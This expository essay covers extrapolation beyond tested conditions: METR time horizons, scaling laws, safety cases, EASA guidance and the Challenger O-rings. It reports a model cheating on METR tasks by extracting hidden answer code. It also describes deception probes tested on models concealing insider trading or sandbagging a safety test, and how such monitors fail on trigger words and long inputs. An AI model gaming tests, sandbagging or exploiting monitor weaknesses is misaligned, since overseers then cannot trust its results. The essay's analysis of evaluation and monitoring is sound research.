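Running a model several times on each task adds less information than it seems to, because the runs tend to give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The number of separate tasks therefore matters more than the number of runs, just as the number of aircraft engines matters more than the number of rows from each engine.

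With so few long tasks, results on short tasks also affect the estimated 50% horizon. METR showed this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a curve that gives a near-zero probability to a failure that occurred. Occasional failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

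Earlier models had the same problem. In 2025 METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that were one to two hours long. *How to game the METR plot* attributes the low estimate to the model's failure on every task in the two-to-four-hour band. The two bands together contained only 14 tasks.

### The correction of March 2026

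On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the slope. Its program should have chosen the h and β that made the results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². This penalty, a common form of complexity tuning, pulled every slope towards zero. For a strong model, whose results are mostly successes, the flatter curve overestimated the 50% horizon. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

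Other defensible choices matter more. The table gives METR's results for Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the end of the task set.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the correction | 12.0 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Without the publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Both changes | 5.3 hours |

The third row depends largely on five machine-learning tasks on which this model did unusually well. The adjustment for errors in task length is an extrapolation. METR added artificial errors to the lengths, measured how the horizon grew, and extended that trend back to zero error. METR considers the result very uncertain.

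All four figures lie within METR's published interval for the model, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. Readers who looked at the interval, and not only the point estimate on the chart, could already see the imprecision METR warned about. But the interval comes from resampling the existing tasks, so it can't account for longer tasks that behave differently.

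### What held-out tasks can settle

METR also compared the curves on held-out data, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The version in which all models share one slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and replaced the straight line in log task length with a flexible curve that can only rise. In five-fold cross-validation over the 79 families, their two models scored better on average than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures they tried.

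Their curve shows that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, and that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the improvement in score came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range with plenty of tasks.

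None of this applies to 100-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian write that there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the roughly linear pattern, and that difficulty could again become flat or steep. The earlier argument about two functions applies here, because both possibilities are consistent with every task METR has.

### Longer tasks and newer estimates

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, nine times the length of the longest task, and METR considers neither figure reliable. By September, METR was using other tests. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, too few to fit the curve used to estimate a time horizon.

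The direct remedy is to extend the tested region, as METR did in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

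A working week is about 40 hours, so the old task set could not have supported that figure. The new set can, but the lengths of its longest tasks are estimates. METR judged that 80% of such estimates in the old set were within a factor of four of the true length. If the estimates for the longest tasks were all twice too high, a horizon of 40 hours would really be 20.

### Forecasting the trend, and predicting real work

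Forecasting next year's horizon requires a second extrapolation, in time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they fit equally well and give similar values for the past, but very different forecasts. Even with the simplest curve, steady exponential growth, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, so two years of growth would multiply the horizon by between 26 and 90.

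The relation between task length and success may be different for real work, which is what people usually want to know about. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A curve that uses only task length gives the same prediction for all tasks of equal length, so it will be wrong wherever the mix of work differs from METR's.

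Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI models' time horizons are far shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that extrapolated benchmark figures are 33 and 41 times as long. Benchmarks probably do overstate the horizon on real tasks, but these ratios combine several errors. The benchmark figures are projected from a general capability index, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks. METR also times people who are new to the task, who can take far longer than an employee who knows the code, so part of the gap comes from measuring task length differently.

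### Scaling laws for task performance

Developers also forecast how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. They train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. The usual curve for the prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters in the model, D the amount of training text, and the other five letters are constants to fit. The form assumes that each increase in size or data helps less than the last and that the loss never falls below E.

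Accuracy on a task is harder to forecast, because small models often score no better than chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and an analyst has models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing. One S-shaped curve predicts scores of 25.0%, 25.2% and 26.3% for these models, and another predicts 25.1%, 25.2% and 25.6%. The standard error of a score is about 1.4 points, so the test cannot show which curve is right. At 10,000 units, the first curve predicts 62% and the second predicts 31%. METR has the opposite problem, with many successes but too few failures to locate the midpoint of its curve.

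In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast a large model's accuracy from small models in two steps. They first predict the large model's loss on the correct answers, which falls smoothly with scale even while accuracy stays at chance, and then convert this loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Using small models that took about 1% as much compute as the large ones, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks, but their errors on other tasks were larger.

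That success is not typical of most tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, accuracy jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend or fell as models grew. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could also change the pattern. A developer who reports only the tasks with smooth curves will therefore make forecasting look more reliable than it is.

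A record of how accurate earlier forecasts were would be better evidence than a close fit. As with held-out regimes, if forecasts had been checked on 19 large models and a twentieth was exchangeable with them, its error would have at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the worst of the 19. Forecasts of 19 tasks for one large model don't count as 19 cases, because a single change in how that model was trained could make all 19 forecasts wrong.

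### Monitors that read activations or text

A monitor is a classifier that flags harmful behaviour by an AI model. Some monitors read the model's text, while others, called activation probes, read the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fitted weight, adds the products and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold.

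Probes can work well outside their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on more realistic cases in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes ranked a random deceptive answer above a random honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats raised an alarm, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

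Part of the difficulty is that harmful conversations are rare in use. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. Even if both error rates stayed as measured, the probe would catch at least 95 of those and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false.

The measured error rates may not hold on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect malicious prompts because the probes did poorly on prompts from new sources. On familiar data, simple classifiers that count short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. Controlled experiments showed that the probes relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. These clues separate harmful from harmless prompts in one collection but can fail in another, as a misleading clue did in the satellite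 images.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes had difficulty when they moved from short inputs to long ones. The way a probe combines its scores may explain this. Suppose a probe scores each word and averages the scores, and that 50 harmful words score 4 while all others score 0. The average is 2 in a text of 100 words but only 0.02 in one of 10,000. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but produces more false alarms in long texts. If each harmless word has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless text of 10,000 words has a 63% chance of at least one. The paper's new probes handled long inputs better, but it concluded that broad generalisation also required varied training data.

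The activations of a newly trained model may have different meanings from the old model's, even if users send the same prompts, so the developer has to refit the probe and test it again. A check on the prompts would not detect this change.

### Which guarantees can apply

Weighted conformal prediction can help when new conversations resemble old ones and only their proportions differ. When the weights are computed from many activations, however, even a small shift can make them useless. Under Maia Polo and Vicente's formula for independent normal variables, a shift of one-twentieth of a standard deviation in each of 4,000 activations would reduce a million labelled conversations to an effective sample size of about 45. Weighting on the probe's final score alone avoids this problem, but it assumes that a given score means the same chance of harm as before. That assumption fails if the probe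 relies on trigger words and harmless users begin to use them.

For time horizons, the most defensible assumption is that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer. This puts an upper limit on ability. If a model completes at most 10% of 30-hour tasks, then it completes at most 10% of longer tasks of the same kind. The limit was useful while models failed the longest tasks, but it is nearly uninformative for a model that completes most of them. The tasks must be of the same kind because a long spell of monitoring a training run may be easier for a model than a short piece of difficult code.

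A limit on the slope would also give a lower limit on the completion rate. If a model completes 60% of 30-hour tasks and loses at most 15 percentage points with each doubling of length, it completes at least 30% of 120-hour tasks. But no conservation law or component specification justifies the 15-point limit, and the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that the slope can change without warning. Scaling laws have the same weakness because their smooth form summarises results from earlier models and does not follow from a known mechanism.

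Zero-failure testing avoids these assumptions about shape, but showing a miss rate below 1% requires 299 independent harmful conversations from actual use. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding 299 means labelling about three million. Developers therefore usually write harmful examples themselves, and the guarantee then covers only conversations like the ones they wrote.

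## Wording and defending the safety claim

A guarantee with such a narrow scope can still be useful if its users know its limits. In safety-critical industries, engineers record those limits in a safety case. It contains a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, evidence for that claim, and an argument that the evidence supports it. Britain's Defence Standard 00-56 ties the claim to "a given application in a given environment", so a safety case for one operating region does not cover another.

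### Where the predictor enters the argument

Suppose a pump's bearing must stay below 90°C, and the plant relies on a learned predictor because the bearing has no permanent temperature sensor. The top claim is that the bearing stays below this limit, but the predictor supports only one step in the argument, that the true temperature is at most 4°C above the prediction. The argument is that if the plant stops the pump at a predicted 86°C, the bearing cannot have passed 90°C.

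This argument has a gap if the 4°C comes from an average guarantee. Suppose the error exceeds 4°C in at most 5% of all readings, but only 2% of readings have predictions between 82 and 86°C. The guarantee would still hold if all of those predictions were more than 4°C too low, and the decision to stop depends on those readings. The plant therefore needs a separate guarantee for high predictions, calibrated on records where the prediction was high.

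The term "safety certificate" has a stricter meaning in control theory. Wang and colleagues define it as a function that proves that, from every state in a certain set, some control keeps the system within its constraints. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so the safety case must also show that the machine behaves like the model.

Each kind of guarantee needs its own assumption written beside it.

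| Guarantee | Assumption to write beside it | Evidence for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score or unweighted conformal interval | New cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones | A split by whole machines or periods, and a record of how staff chose the cases |
| Reweighted score or interval | The relation is unchanged, the old data could have included every new input, and the weights are right | Design and maintenance records, and the weight of each new input |
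| Robust interval with radius r | The shift is no larger than r, in a named distance | A physical limit, or the sizes of earlier shifts |
| Bound from a slope limit or physical law | The limit or law holds all the way from the data to the new input | Component tests under the new conditions |
| Failure-free tests | The tests are independent and match the conditions of use, and the design has not changed | The test log and design records |

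An error estimate from unlabelled inputs is better used to withdraw a safety claim than to support one, because the estimate can stay low even when the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.

A predictor may also depend on an input that never varied in the data. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) considers two models that differ only in the weight they give to such an input. While the input stays at zero, the models make identical predictions, so their accuracy, calibration, coverage and any other score on the certification data are the same. An engineer can still distinguish them by inspecting their weights. Once the input starts to vary, one of the models can fail. When it varied slightly, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the models' coverage differed by less than 0.005, while a measure of the difference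 in their sensitivities stayed near 0.4.

A safety case should therefore list the inputs that barely varied and state how much the prediction changes with each. Shakhovska and colleagues argue that a buyer without access to the model's internals cannot certify before deployment that it is free of this kind of failure. That seems too pessimistic for an input the buyer already suspects, since the buyer can vary it artificially and watch the prediction. Neither check shows how much the prediction should change. If every pump has stood in a room at 20 to 22°C, a predictor that ignores room temperature may look safer, but it will be the wrong choice if bearings run hotter in hot rooms.

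### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them under human oversight. Applicants should define an operational design domain, which lists parameters such as weather or camera blur with a permitted range for each. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, so a domain can exclude an untried combination such as high speed with heavy load. If the predictor performs poorly in some conditions, the applicant can exclude them by making the predictor's domain smaller than the aircraft's. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) also defines the domain through parameters and data, whereas developers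 of self-driving cars usually start from scenarios.

The data should be complete and representative with respect to this domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and count the data points in each. Six parameters with five bands each give 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. EASA expects applicants to judge completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert work.

For safety-related uses, EASA wants a test set that shares no data points with the training and validation sets. Randomly splitting rows from the same aircraft engines would meet this condition but still produce intervals that are too narrow, so an applicant with such data should keep all the rows from each engine in the same set. EASA also warns that developers who revise a model after a poor test result may need a new test set.

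Applicants should also give a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the error in development and the error in operation, with a stated probability. One such bound uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With n training examples, the gap is below

√( (d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a family with d = 1,000,000, limiting the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. A Hoeffding bound from a separate test set needs about 18,400 examples for one fixed model at 95% confidence, whatever the model's complexity. EASA acknowledges that complexity-based bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests test-set bounds in the meantime. Both kinds assume that the data and the operational inputs come from the same distribution, so neither applies outside it.

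For operation outside the domain, EASA asks for a system that detects unfamiliar inputs, monitors its domain and performance, and records data. Applicants should test the model on out-of-distribution cases. They may add synthetic data for conditions at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, but that data can be no more accurate than the simulator that produced it. EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning in service.

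### Which texts are binding

Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. A regulator can make it binding for a single project through a special condition, an extra requirement used when existing rules don't fit a new technology. EASA reports in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that it already applies its concept papers this way. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority gives the reason for such a condition in *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, where it finds that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

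EASA's newer texts are drafts. Its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, date from November 2025, according to its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not responded to them by September, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends it to advanced automation, where there may be no person present during the operation. Comments were due by 12 August.

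AMLAS, a voluntary method from the University of York, provides templates for safety arguments about machine learning. Its six stages run from scoping to deployment. Developers have to justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for the intended environment, and then test the finished model on data the development team has not seen.

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for road vehicles, covers unsafe behaviour caused by faults in an AI element or by what the BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* calls "output insufficiencies". A wrong prediction in unfamiliar conditions can therefore be a safety problem even if all the hardware works. A UN working document on vehicle regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists distribution shift and insufficient test coverage among the risks of AI, but offers only illustrative practices for managing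 them.

EASA's guidance and AMLAS both tie test evidence to a stated domain, and a held-out score does not count under either as evidence for conditions outside that domain. EASA's 2026 paper calls for evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain" and suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for.

### Validation domain and application domain

Engineers who rely on simulations similarly distinguish the validation domain, the conditions in which they have compared the simulation with experiments, from the application domain, the conditions in which they will use it. If the application domain extends further, they need an argument for relying on the simulation outside the validation domain.

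Nuclear engineers have a written rule for extrapolating beyond their data in criticality safety, the work of ensuring that stored or processed nuclear material cannot sustain a chain reaction. The multiplication factor k must stay below 1. Analysts calculate k for benchmark experiments and measure their program's bias, its average error. ANSI/ANS-8.1, a voluntary American standard that the US nuclear regulator endorses, lets them extend the trend in the bias beyond the range of the experiments. For a large extension, they should also use other calculation methods to better estimate the bias and its uncertainty.

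Suppose a program's values of k are 0.004 too low for uranium enriched to 3% and 0.006 too low at 5%. Extrapolating this bias in a straight line gives 0.008 at 7%. With a safety margin of 0.05, the calculated k must stay below 1 − 0.008 − 0.05 = 0.942. If the bias at 7% were 0.03, almost four times the extrapolated value, the true k would still be below 0.972.

Like the O-ring curve, this is an extrapolation, but the analysts extrapolate only a small correction to a calculation based on well-tested physics, and the margin is several times larger than the correction. The O-ring analysts had to extrapolate the entire probability of damage.

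### Model wordings for the three cases

A usable claim states its bound, the probability that it holds, its assumptions and the events that end it. For a new region that overlaps the data, the plant could write this about its pump:

> Next year, at least 95% of bearing temperatures will fall within the stated intervals, on average over possible sets of 200 calibration records. At full speed alone, the guaranteed share is 91%. The claim assumes that the pump runs at full speed for no more than half the time, that old and new readings at each speed are exchangeable, and that the bearing, lubricant and sensors stay the same. The plant will withdraw the claim if any of these conditions fails, or if 11 or more of 100 checked readings miss their intervals.

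If the checked readings are independent, a set of 100 reaches that trigger about 1% of the time when coverage is exactly 95%, and about 90% of the time when coverage has fallen to 85%.

For a region beyond the data, the bus company could use its slope limit:

> A fully charged bus of this type can travel at least 120 km at any temperature from −5°C down to −12.5°C. The measurements at −5°C support this with 95% confidence. The claim assumes that the range falls by at most 4 km per degree and that the battery software does not cut the power in this interval. The company will withdraw the claim after any change to the battery, heater or software, or if a bus has a measured range below 126 km at −10°C.

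The last trigger tests the slope limit. The lower bound at −10°C is 130 km, and a measurement may be 4 km too low, so a reading below 126 km would contradict the assumptions even though the bus could still complete its route.

For a changed relation, the haulage firm has no claim until it has tested the new brake pads. After 19 test stops with a largest error of 8 metres, it could write:

> With the new pads, the next stop will be within 8 metres of the predicted distance with probability at least 95%, on average over possible sets of 19 test stops. The claim assumes that the stop is exchangeable with the test stops, which used these pads at normal speeds and loads on normal roads. The firm will withdraw the claim when it next changes the type of pad, when the pads are thinner than those it tested, or if four of 20 checked stops fall outside this range.

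If coverage is exactly 95%, the probability of four or more misses in 20 independent stops is 1.6%. To be 95% confident in the coverage from its own set of test stops, a firm needs 59 stops instead of 19.

### Claims that the O-ring data could have supported

The tested region includes 60°F, but no earlier flight launched at exactly that temperature. If colder launches are never safer, the three flights at 53, 57 and 58°F give upper limits on the risk at 60°F. Four of their 18 field joints were damaged, and all three crews survived.

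> At 60°F, the chance of heat damage to a given field joint is at most 44%, and the chance of losing the shuttle through a joint failure is at most 63%. Each bound has 95% confidence. The claim assumes that colder launches are never safer, that the outcomes are independent, and that the joints are like those on the three colder flights. NASA will withdraw the claim if the joint, the putty or the leak check changes, or if hot gas damages a secondary ring in a field joint at 60°F or above.

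The 63% comes from solving (1 − p)³ = 0.05. The 20 warmer flights cannot lower it, because under the assumption they may have been safer, so the flight record alone was not enough to certify a launch at 60°F as safe, even though that temperature was within the tested range. The logistic curve gives a much lower chance of damage, 14% per joint, but using it requires trusting the formula. It also does not give the chance that damage leads to disaster.

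At 31°F, the four coldest flights support only lower limits:

> At 31°F, the chance of heat damage to a given field joint is at least 8.6%, and the chance of damage to at least one of the six is at least 42%. The flight data give no upper limit below 100% on the chance of losing the shuttle. The lower bounds have 95% confidence and assume that damage never becomes less likely as the temperature falls and that joints are independent. Thiokol advises against launching and will review this advice after testing full-size joints at 31°F or below.

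An engineer could have calculated these limits with a pocket calculator the evening before the launch. These limits would have quantified the engineers' concern without an estimate of the risk of disaster. Testing the joints enough to reverse the advice would have taken much longer. Even 29 tests of a complete set of six joints, all without failure, would have shown only that the risk was below 10%.

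### When limited evidence is enough

Engineers disagree about how much of an operating region they have to test. Those who want to test every operating condition can cite the space shuttle's O-rings, where there was a physical argument for flying. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius. NASA called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman objected, in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion meant something was wrong. His objection shows that a safety margin means little if engineers don't understand what is reducing it.

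Testing every condition is rarely possible, though. It would take 299 failure-free tests to show with 95% confidence that failures in a single box are rarer than 1 in 100, and about 4.7 million tests to show this for each of the 15,625 boxes. EASA does not demand this. It wants the effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the system, and a tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its output.

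Keevers recommends restricting a model's domain when rival models agree on the data but differ outside it. He also recommends designed experiments and review by people outside the development team. These measures cost far less than testing everything. Outside reviewers might have questioned the safety factor of three before the launch.

The nuclear rule shows that a physical argument and a margin can justify some use beyond the data. This justification is most convincing when the physics determines most of the answer and the margin is large compared with the part analysts must extrapolate. When a learned predictor is not based on a physical law, the whole answer is an extrapolation, and no one knows how large a margin would be enough.

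Monitored introduction works when the first failure does little harm and is easy to detect. The bus company can send a relief bus behind each service on the first cold mornings, so that a flat battery delays passengers only briefly and the company gets a measurement. NASA had no equivalent for a launch with a crew. Monitoring also takes a long time to establish that failures are rare. After a thousand independent trips without a failure, a company can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330, so if it needs a rate of 1 in 10,000, it must rely on its physical argument and margins for years.

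Limited tests are therefore most useful where the physical argument is most likely to fail, such as at the coldest temperature and wherever the mechanism might change. For the buses, that means running the battery and its software in a cold chamber down to −25°C before any passengers travel at that temperature. This test would reveal a power cut at −15°C that any number of trips at −10°C would miss.
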